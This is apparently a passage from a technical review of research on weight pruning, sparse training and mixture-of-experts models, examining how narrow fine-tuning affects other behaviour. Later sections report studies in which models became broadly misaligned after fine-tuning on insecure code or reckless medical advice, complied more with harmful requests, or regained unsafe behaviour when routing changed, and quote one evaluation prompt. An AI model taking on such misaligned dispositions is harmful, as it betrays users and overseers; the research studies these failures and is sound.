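Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested pruning after training on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then fine-tuned the model to recover accuracy. Because fine-tuning alone can change neurons, the study also included a dense model fine-tuned without pruning.

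| Measure | Dense | Dense, fine-tuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| selectivity of neurons | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| classes per neuron | 25 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| circuit size, % of nodes | 15.0 | – | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| shared core as % of circuit size | 17.7 | – | 18.4 | 19.7 |

Modularity is high when the weights divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. Selectivity measures how well a neuron separates images of one class from the rest, with 0.5 meaning chance. It covers the 50 neurons in the last block that matter most to each class. The number of classes per neuron is the exponential of the entropy Zhang reports, so the dense model's value is the same as that of a neuron that responds equally to 25 classes.

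Pruning made the weights much more modular, but the neurons were less selective than in the original model. Most of the drop in selectivity came from fine-tuning. Pruning to 70% raised selectivity a little in DeiT-III but lowered it in a second model.

The circuits for individual classes did not become simpler either. Zhang prevented the normalization steps from amplifying the remaining activations, an effect that had distorted circuits in the English-story replication. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The shared core, meaning the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits, also grew slightly.

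In another experiment, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored the removed weights inside one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to that class, measured by log-probability and summed over classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Changing weights chosen for one class can therefore considerably affect another, though part of this effect is probably a general repair of the network.

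### Why pruning may differ from sparse training

Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars. Its input weights are 0.9 from a cat feature, 0.8 from a car feature, and less than 0.1 from each of eight other inputs. If the inputs are about equally strong, pruning 80% of the weights removes the eight small ones. The neuron is left with two connections but is just as polysemantic as before. Training with a limit on the number of nonzero weights could instead move the car feature to another neuron.

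This fits Zhang's explanation that training can organize computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights after dense training has already organized the computation. Wanda also ranks weights without using class information, so it isn't designed to keep a neuron's connections to one class and remove those to another.

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size for weight-sparse language models counts edges, and by a similar count Zhang's pruned circuits were also much smaller, so the contrast is weaker than it seems. The language models were also far sparser, and images may differ from text. The constraint doesn't strictly have to be present from the start of training, since Gao and colleagues began with dense weights and removed them gradually, and Yang and colleagues initialized MoE-X from a trained dense model. The important factor may be how much a network can reorganize after the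 constraint is introduced. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would test this more directly.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, extracted smaller circuits from a dense model without training a new one. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zero. This introduces new units between $A$ and $B$, each with few connections on either side. In models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders, tools that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer with sparsely active features. Dense weights therefore contain some separable structure that doesn't line up with the original neurons, which pruning keeps as its units. Factoring a matrix alone wouldn't limit off-target change, because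 the model computes nearly the same function. A developer would have to fine-tune the sparse factors instead of the original weights and measure whether the updates stayed more local.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary dense models

All these designs are meant to fix heavy feature sharing between neurons in dense networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how bad the problem is. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, chooses a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest.

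About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies had often analysed what a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons inside the layer, and circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

Some of the neurons had recognizable roles. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons for Texas and for saying a capital that were active when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

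A sparse circuit shows that a task uses few neurons, but those neurons may also serve many other tasks. In the distillation experiment, each feature was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, while each of those neurons served about 150 features. Someone tracing one feature through that layer would find a small circuit, even though the network's neurons are heavily shared. One of the Llama neurons that helped produce "Austin" had a description covering words ending in "un" generally.

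*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined neurons' weaker activations as well as their strongest. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B had about as consistent a meaning as transcoder features when only the strongest activations were considered, but were noticeably less consistent across the full range. In the later layers of several models, about half or more of the transcoders' feature activity came from features that closely matched single neurons. Far fewer features matched in early layers.

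Dense networks also lacked neurons for narrow features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase for 76% of them, and the best dense neuron almost never was. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron was most active on the right phrase for 20%, which suggests that a larger pool of neurons leaves more room for specific features.

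The weaker, mixed activations seem to matter little for predictions, since keeping only the strongest neurons in a layer, with a learned linear correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. But the weak activations could still matter in training. Suppose two inputs each activate 50 neurons at strength 1 that are inactive on the other input, and both activate another 10,000 neurons at 0.05. The weak neurons contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ to the dot product, and the off-target ratio in the outgoing matrix is $25/75$, or one third. Adam's equal-sized first steps could increase this ratio. If the weak neurons were exactly zero, the ratio would be zero.

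The premise that dense neurons are shared between features therefore holds, but in a weaker form. The strongest activations of dense neurons in later layers are often specific, and sharing is more evident in weak activations and early layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs, including gated layers that multiply two signals to give each neuron's activation, already encourage this specificity. If so, sparse training may improve less on current models than on the older, ungated designs that served as baselines for MoE-X and the Sparse Transformer. The chess results suggest the opposite, however, because a gated dense model had a reconstruction score of 0.394, well below the ungated baseline's 0.608.

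## What experts in released models specialize in

In toy models, dividing neurons into the experts of a mixture of experts (MoE) reduced the overlap between artificial features. Researchers have since examined whether neurons in the experts of released MoE models have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons in dense layers, and what each expert as a whole specializes in.

Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. The developers of OLMoE and of DeepSeek's models described experts that prefer broad domains, such as code or biology. The developers of Mixtral found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts chosen to process it, and other researchers traced routing to syntax or to particular tokens. The answer affects how far the effects of retraining an expert might spread. If an expert handled only medicine, a developer could retrain it with little risk to other subjects.

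### Finding a concept in a few neurons

Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in experts and dense layers with k-sparse probing, which measures how well the best $k$ neurons predict a concept:

1. Collect tokens that have the concept, such as being part of a LaTeX denominator, and tokens that don't.
2. Keep the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept from those $k$ activations alone.
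4. Score the classifier on tokens held back from training.

The score is F1, or $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the classifier's detections that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of real cases that it detects. A perfect classifier scores 1. If one neuron predicts a concept as well as 64 do, that neuron closely tracks the concept. If the score keeps rising with $k$, the layer spreads the concept over many neurons.

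The study covered six dense models, six MoE models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX properties, 20 code properties and 10 simple text properties, such as containing a digit. Herbst and colleagues began with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of which had the concept's property. For each expert, they used only the tokens that the router sent to it. They probed every layer, and every expert in the MoE models, and reported the best result for each concept.

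Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense layers usually needed several. The gap was largest at $k=1$ and appeared in all four groups of concepts.

Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B to check whether MoE models score higher only because they have more parameters. Both models have about seven billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about one billion per token. OLMoE scored much higher, so total parameter count can't explain the gap. The number of neurons might explain it, since OLMoE has about 1.05 million in its experts and OLMo-7B has about 350,000 in its feed-forward layers.

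Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored higher than dense models but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Mixtral may be a poor reference point for this trend. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that its experts differ little because of upcycling, meaning that they started as copies of a dense model's layer.

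### How much the choice of expert could explain

Reporting only the best of many experts can raise the scores even if no expert has cleaner neurons. Herbst and colleagues describe a single split into training and test tokens, with no separate set for choosing the best expert, so an expert can score highest partly by chance. Chance matters more when there are more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens for each, and sparser routing usually leads to both.

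A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every probe in every model has a true accuracy of 80%, the probes' errors are independent, and the router divides tokens evenly among the experts. The best observed accuracy would then be roughly as follows:

| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each | Best observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
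| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Chance alone would produce both the advantage of experts over dense layers and the trend with sparser routing. It would also make the gap largest at $k=1$, where scores have the most room to rise. Real probes aren't independent or equally good, so these figures show only that the bias could be large.

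The router's filtering could also raise scores by leaving an expert with mostly tokens that have the concept. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens with and without the concept before filtering and don't report rebalancing them afterwards. If a share $p$ of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.67 for an even split but 0.95 when 90% of the tokens have the concept. Choosing the best expert would favor such cases, in which the score comes mostly from the router's selection of tokens and very little from the neuron.

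This separation by the router could still limit off-target change, because tokens routed elsewhere don't update the expert. But it isn't evidence that the expert's neurons are less polysemantic.

The method also measures the best case, so a model could score perfectly with 58 neurons that each detect a single feature and a million that respond to several. Because the LaTeX examples come from ArXiv papers and the code examples from GitHub, a neuron that detects both denominators and cooking terms could probably pass as one that detects only denominators.

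Neurons in experts may still be cleaner than those in dense layers, since MoE models also did better in the chess and two-word-phrase tests. A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, rebalance the tokens after routing, and divide the dense layer's neurons into as many groups as there are experts.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts. They gave it the 20 passages in which an expert added most to the residual stream, along with the tokens the expert made more likely. A second language model used the description to separate ten new passages for that expert from ten belonging to other experts. With most descriptions, it achieved an F1 above 0.8.

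Many of the experts were narrowly specialized. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes, and a Qwen3 expert continues text about Iranian administrative districts. Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad domains or single tokens.

They supported this by grouping the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. In OLMoE's late layers, the tokens an expert promoted differed from the layer's average far more when grouped into 5,000 narrow clusters than into 10 broad ones. This is good evidence that the experts aren't purely broad specialists. But an expert with several unrelated tasks would produce the same pattern, because the narrow clusters it promotes could be spread across all the broad ones.

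The descriptions might also miss such an expert's other tasks, since they rely on the passages where its output is strongest. If its output is strong when it closes brackets and weak when it processes recipes, the top 20 passages will all show it closing brackets.

### Experts with many unrelated topics

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reason that text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They asked whether those handled by the same expert are related, as anatomy and diseases are. They propose that an expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features, which they call superposed specialization.

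Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as stand-ins for the topics and tested OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The router selects an expert when the expert's score exceeds a threshold set by the other experts' scores. They estimated how much each SAE feature helped an expert pass this threshold and took the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens sent to that expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

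If an expert covered one coherent domain, all 20 features should be in one cluster. If the features were random and the clusters equally large, the expected number of clusters would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related but far from a single topic. Some descriptions of experts combined C preprocessor directives with spices and herbs, or medical conditions with electronic components.

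The count is a rough measure. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten spread across ten others would occupy 11 clusters, even though half its features concern one subject. A real domain such as medicine might also span several of the 50 clusters, so requiring exactly one is strict. However, unequal cluster sizes would lower the number expected by chance below 16.6, and the experts would then look less coherent than the comparison with that figure suggests.

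Two further results suggest that most experts handle a mix of content. Lasy and colleagues tracked about ten million tokens from 16 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts strongly preferred GitHub or ArXiv, but most received each kind of text at close to its overall rate. Predicting the router's choice accurately also took many features. In layer 20, predictions had an F1 of 0.28 with only the strongest feature on each token and 0.79 with all 128 active features.

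They also compared their own descriptions, which cover 45 features per expert, with ones made using Herbst and colleagues' method. The older method scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, and the new one scored 0.60 and 0.49. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier figures above 0.8, because only 15% of passages in the new test were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26, and the negative passages were random. But for 19% of OLMoE's experts, the older method's description was so narrow that it scored zero, which suggests that an expert's strongest task often accounts for little of what the router sends it.

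### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons. One is that topics that rarely appear together, such as medical conditions and electronic components, can share an expert with little interference. This applies to experts the argument that Elhage and colleagues made for superposition. Lasy and colleagues offer it as a theoretical argument and did not test it by training models.

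The other reason is load balancing, the part of the training objective that rewards spreading tokens evenly across experts. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and a training batch contains one legal document and one medical document of equal length. To give each expert the same number of tokens, the router must spread the legal text over at least 32 experts. If it has to do this in every batch, it can't reserve a few experts for law.

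Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a mathematical version of this argument for the standard linear router. Suppose each token's vector is $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to the whole batch and $\xi_i$ is specific to the token. They prove that, when scores are small, the router can balance the load well only if $\mu$ raises every expert's score by almost the same amount, and so barely affects which experts are chosen. In a batch of legal text, $\mu$ would include whatever marks the text as legal, so those features would have little influence on a well-balanced router's choices.

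This may explain an earlier finding that models lose their specialization by topic when developers balance the load within small batches. The explanation applies less well when each batch covers many subjects. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, so load balancing convincingly explains its mixed experts only if the developers balanced it within smaller portions of each batch.

### The standing committee

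Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the same few experts handle much of the computation in every domain. They call this group a "standing committee" and look for it in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. For every question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token, then averaged them within each domain. An expert was a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token. They kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with small variation between domains.

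The committees had between one and five members. The study's summary describes them as carrying the majority of routing weight, but its layer-by-layer results show this in only 15 of 90 layers:

| Model | Experts per layer | Lowest share of routing weight | Median share | Highest share | Layers above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 14.5% | 28% | 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 20.4% | 42% | 70.5% | 10 of 26 |
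| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 14.2% | 40% | 67.0% | 5 of 48 |

These are still large shares for so few experts. The figures exclude DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two shared experts, which run on every token. The model's developers added them to handle common knowledge, but some of the routed experts evidently still became generalists.

Measuring routing at the last token may exaggerate the effect. Exam prompts usually end in the same few words, such as "Answer:", and the router will send similar final tokens to similar experts whatever the question is about. This could also explain why a few experts get so much weight although training rewards even use, since they may get heavy weight on one kind of token and ordinary weight on the rest.

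Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the 14 layers they reported, they again found committees of one to four experts, which carried 12% to 66% of the weight. But only eight of the 32 committee members they had found in those layers with exam questions were also on the committees for web text. That is more overlap than chance would give, but too little for a fixed group that serves all inputs.

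Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that an expert's role can depend on when researchers observe it. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question.

To test whether committees matter, Wang, Xu and colleagues disabled one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one, and the model often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they did not disable random experts or other heavily used ones for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on these experts, but not that it depends on them more than on other experts used about as often.

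### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

Individual neurons can be cleaner even when the expert they belong to handles unrelated topics. For example, an expert with 1,000 neurons might have 100 that respond only to C preprocessor directives and another 100 that respond only to spices. Probing would find clean neurons for both topics, while analyzing the router would show that it sends both topics to the same expert. If the expert also had a few neurons for commas and articles such as "the", it would receive tokens from every domain.

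Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for this arrangement in six MoE models. They used nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, most of them in both free-form and multiple-choice formats. They scored each neuron by the size of its total contribution to the layer's output:

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\, a(t)\big)^2}$$

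Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p(t)$ is its expert's router weight, and $w$ is the vector through which the neuron writes to the residual stream. In each layer, they kept the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each group of text.

Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

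Differences in routing could cause part of this gap, because a neuron contributes only when its expert runs. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for all kinds of text and only the number selected per expert varied. Different groups would then have shared 29% to 49% of their neurons. The observed overlap was about 60% of that level in five of the models and about 30% in the sixth, so different subjects rely on partly different neurons even within the same expert.

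Another test counted only tokens that occur in every group of text, to check whether vocabulary explains the result. In OLMoE, this doubled the overlap between groups from 24% to 48%, so some of the sharing comes from common tokens. But in all six models, most of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The models therefore tend to use different neurons for the same common word in a medical text and in a program.

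These results partly support each view of specialization. Some experts favor particular domains. Between 13% and 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important for only one group of text, and the router tended to send those experts more of that group's tokens. But the same experts also held neurons for other groups. Token identity matters too, and the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe may be the strongest of an expert's several roles.

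The results don't show that the neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that is important only for medical text may still respond to many unrelated things within medicine. Selecting the top neurons also leaves out weak activations, which can account for much of the coupling between updates in dense layers. The features in *RouterInterp* are much narrower than the broad subjects Zhou and colleagues compared, so nobody has yet checked whether topics that share an expert, such as C directives and spices, use separate neurons within it.

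### What changing a whole expert would affect

None of these studies trained a model on a new topic and measured what else changed, so what follows about off-target change is an inference. If most experts handle several unrelated topics, training a whole expert on one topic could also change how the model handles the others. For example, fine-tuning the expert that handles both C directives and spices could affect how the model writes recipes, even if the training data is all C code.

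The size of the effect would depend on how much the topics' neurons overlap inside the expert. A small update for C code would leave recipes nearly unchanged if the two topics use entirely separate neurons, but routing can't protect recipes if the neurons are the same, because both kinds of text run through the same expert. The interference argument gives some reason to expect overlap, since it implies that pretraining creates little pressure to separate topics that never appear together. The neuron overlaps measured by Zhou and colleagues suggest that broad subjects are partially separated.

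Updating a standing-committee expert would probably risk wider side effects, because many inputs in every domain pass through it. A developer who chooses experts by how often they run on the new data could easily select committee members, since those run often on almost any data. Comparing each expert's use on the new data with its use on ordinary text would help exclude committee members.

The damage is also harder to notice when unrelated topics share an expert. A developer who fine-tunes on C code would test other programming languages and general reasoning, but might not think to test recipes. Listing the SAE features that lead to each updated expert would show which other topics to test.

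## Ordinary fine-tuning of sparse and expert-based models

Researchers can measure how much training on one topic affects others by fine-tuning whole models and testing them on unrelated material. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any part of the network that the developer makes trainable, including attention, so any protection for other topics has to come from the architecture.

Most of the experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so it has far fewer adjustable numbers than the original matrix.

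### Emergent misalignment in mixture-of-experts models

In the insecure-code experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model gpt-oss-20b gave more misaligned answers than any dense model except Gemma-2 2B. It gave 70 more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. The largest such difference in a dense model was 47, in Gemma-2 9B.

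An MoE can become broadly misaligned after narrow training, but these numbers don't show whether routing made that more or less likely. Different developers trained the models on different data and taught them to behave as assistants in different ways. Size alone could outweigh any effect of routing, since the count fell from 97 to 6 within the dense Gemma family. The count also leaves out incoherent answers, so a model that fine-tuning damages more could score better. The LoRA corrections covered attention and feed-forward matrices, but the paper doesn't specify whether they reached the experts in gpt-oss-20b. If they didn't, the misalignment came from changes to weights that every token uses.

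In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models, seven of them MoEs. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, usually with two random seeds. The models then completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the score was after insecure code than after secure code, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

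| Model | Type | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | MoE | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | MoE | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | dense | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | dense | 0.33 | −0.37* |
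| Llama-3.1-8B | dense | 0.07 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | dense | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | dense | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The only two models that became misaligned with both seeds are MoEs. They are also very large, and the study includes no open dense model above 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture, but they can't separate the two effects with the models they tested. Their measure of size is also debatable for MoEs, because it counts all parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so ranking models by active parameters would make the trend with size much weaker.

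The two studies disagree about gpt-oss-20b, which showed no significant misalignment here. They used different questions, judges and training settings. Minegishi and colleagues updated the model after every 16 examples and Schreiber and Goldstein after every 128, so the first group made eight times as many updates for the same amount of data. Because the results for one model differ this much, it would be unwise to compare an MoE from one study with a dense model from another.

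Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice significantly lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models. This is a weaker test of off-target change, because many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and safety, which the medical data also covers. It does show that the bad advice affected how all seven MoEs responded to other questions about harm.

In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of about 40, but its alignment score had not yet fallen significantly. Most of the drop came later. The dense Llama-3.1-70B also became misaligned late, after learning 87% of the task. If the off-target ratio had stayed constant, alignment would have fallen in step as the models learned the task. The single-step algebra therefore leaves out something important about how misalignment develops in both kinds of model.

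### Dense models and their expert-based counterparts

Comparing dense models and MoEs from the same family removes some of these differences. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four such pairs on mathematics and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

On three ordinary mathematics datasets, harmful compliance rose less in the MoEs than in the dense models. The average changes were 1.6, 2.2 and 6.5 percentage points in the dense models and 0.3, −0.3 and 3.6 in the MoEs. Yan and colleagues conclude that MoEs are less vulnerable, but their other two datasets complicate this. Both contain longer worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8k. A language model rewrote the solutions to take mental shortcuts in one dataset, such as seeking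 confirmation instead of checking an answer, and to remove such shortcuts in the other.

The table gives the change in percentage points, with the dense model first and the MoE second.

| Pair | GSM8k | Long solutions, shortcuts removed | Long solutions, shortcuts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9 / 0 | −6 / −2 | 22 / 21 |
| Phi3.5-Mini / Phi3.5-MoE | 6 / 1 | −7 / −1 | 21 / 6 |
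| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | 11 / 14 | 0 / 29 | 8 / 36 |
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 0 / 5 |

Mixtral accounts for most of the disagreement. It changed more than Mistral-7B on all five datasets, while the Qwen and Phi MoEs mostly changed less than their dense partners. Mixtral is also the model whose experts may have started as copies of one dense layer and differ little from one another. If its experts never became distinct, routing would probably give little protection, but this is only a guess based on one model.

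The pairs aren't closely matched either. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about as many parameters per token as Qwen3-4B, but it has more than seven times as many in total. A larger model may need smaller changes to learn the same mathematics. The models also had different training histories, and some started with different rates of harmful compliance, which left them different amounts of room to change.

In a control experiment from the same study, the models trained on the same mathematics questions but only had to copy text from them. Harmful compliance fell by 0.05 points, compared with an increase of 5.27 points when the models learned to reason. Training on mathematics questions was therefore not enough by itself to weaken safety.

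### How changes spread past separate experts

The experiments so far don't show where in an MoE the off-target change comes from. Schreiber and Goldstein trained attention along with the feed-forward layers, so their models could have learned bad behaviour in weights that every token uses. This is plausible, since a few attention heads accounted for much of the misalignment in the dense Qwen model that Haseeb and Tahir studied.

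Changes inside an expert can also affect tokens that never use it. The expert writes to the residual stream of one token, and attention in later layers passes that information to later tokens. Suppose a layer's router picks 8 of 128 experts at random for each token. It then has a 94% chance of skipping a given expert on any one token, but only a 4% chance of skipping it on all 50 tokens of a short prompt. Real routers aren't random, and an expert for Chinese may never run on an English prompt. But a prompt on a new topic will usually contain a few tokens that use a modified expert.

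Always-active experts weaken the separation more directly. The off-target ratio in the earlier formula for separate experts includes an overlap factor, which is zero when inputs $A$ and $B" have no expert in common. Suppose a layer also has one shared expert with a weight of 1 on every token, and $A$ uses two routed experts with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Even if $B$ uses entirely different routed experts, the factor is now $1/(1 + 0.73^2 + 0.27^2) \approx 0.62$. Emergent misalignment doesn't require shared experts, however, since Qwen3-235B has none and still became misaligned.

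Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, attribute forgetting to attention for a different reason. Before a token reaches the router, attention has combined signals from many heads into a single vector. That vector may carry the text's subject, the writer's opinion, and the token's frequency and position. The router makes one choice for the whole combination, so many different combinations go to the same expert.

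They measured this mixing with an effective number of combinations. If a share $p_c$ of an expert's tokens have combination $c$, the number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

Four equally common combinations give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. After training on a new task, the loss on old-task tokens rose more for experts with a higher number.

This supports the idea that mixed experts forget more, but other explanations remain. Chen and colleagues compared groups of experts that handled similar amounts of old-task text, but they don't report matching the groups on new-task text. An expert that handles many combinations probably also receives more of the new data, and so changes more.

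Their explanation also fits poorly with the gradient argument. They found that different combinations produce nearly perpendicular gradients, and they treat this as a source of interference. To first order, though, a step along one gradient doesn't change the loss of an input whose gradient is perpendicular to it. They avoid this problem in their theorem linking mixing to forgetting by assuming that an update has some chance of harming each combination it isn't well aligned with.

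Chen and colleagues then split each token's vector into slices and gave each slice its own router and experts. On a sequence of eight tasks, they compared this design with LoRAMoE, which adds small LoRA experts to a pretrained dense model. The average accuracy loss on earlier tasks fell from 11.2 to 4.5 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 5.5 to 5.1 in Qwen3-8B. If mixing before the router were the main cause of forgetting, splitting the vector should have helped the larger model more than it did. Both models had experts added after pretraining, so they may behave differently from models trained with experts from the beginning.

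### When the router changes

Fine-tuning can also change which experts a token uses. A router computes its scores as $s = W_r x$ (leaving out the constant term), so for small changes

$$\Delta s \approx \Delta W_r\, x + W_r\, \Delta x$$

The first term comes from training the router, and the second comes from changes in earlier layers that alter the token's vector. Freezing the router removes only the first term.

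Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts, and their scores for a token are 2, 1, 0.9 and −1. The second expert gets 27% of the weight. If training on other data raises the third score to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second and gets 29% of the weight. More than a quarter of the mixture then comes from a different expert, even if no expert's parameters have changed.

Routing can be stable even when score differences are small. In a 500-million-parameter model described in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026), one kind of router gave its options nearly equal scores, but adding the random noise used in training left its choices unchanged on 85% to 98% of tokens, depending on the layer. Fine-tuning may disrupt routing more than noise of the same size, because it can push many tokens' scores in the same direction.

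*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) presents evidence that fine-tuning changes behaviour through the router. Training all the parameters of MoE models to refuse harmful requests made them safer, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers restored the original routing. The models had partly learned to send harmful requests to experts that were already safe, and the training left some unsafe experts uncorrected. A later change to the routing, even one caused by training on an unrelated subject, could therefore bring back the unsafe behaviour.

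Keeping load balancing during fine-tuning on narrow data may spread changes further, because it pushes the router to send that data to many experts, and training then changes all of them. But removing it can hurt learning. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 59.8% to 58.0% without the load-balancing term. In the same study, using several experts helped in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another, when each stage had its own router and group of experts, but not when all stages shared them.

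The router and experts can also become mismatched, because an expert adapts to the tokens it currently receives and the router may then start sending it different ones. *PASs-MoE* (2026) reduced this problem in models with added LoRA experts by weighting each expert according to how the input activates that expert's matrices, instead of using a separately learned router.

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) analyzes a simplified case mathematically. Each task $n$ has an ideal weight vector $w_n$, and the router picks one expert per task. If expert $m$ handles the task, its error is

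$$\lVert w^{(m)} - w_n \rVert^2$$

Forgetting in a model with one expert grows with the squared distances between the tasks' ideal weights. If the model has several experts, the router can learn to send tasks with different ideal weights to different experts, but training converges only if the router eventually stops updating.

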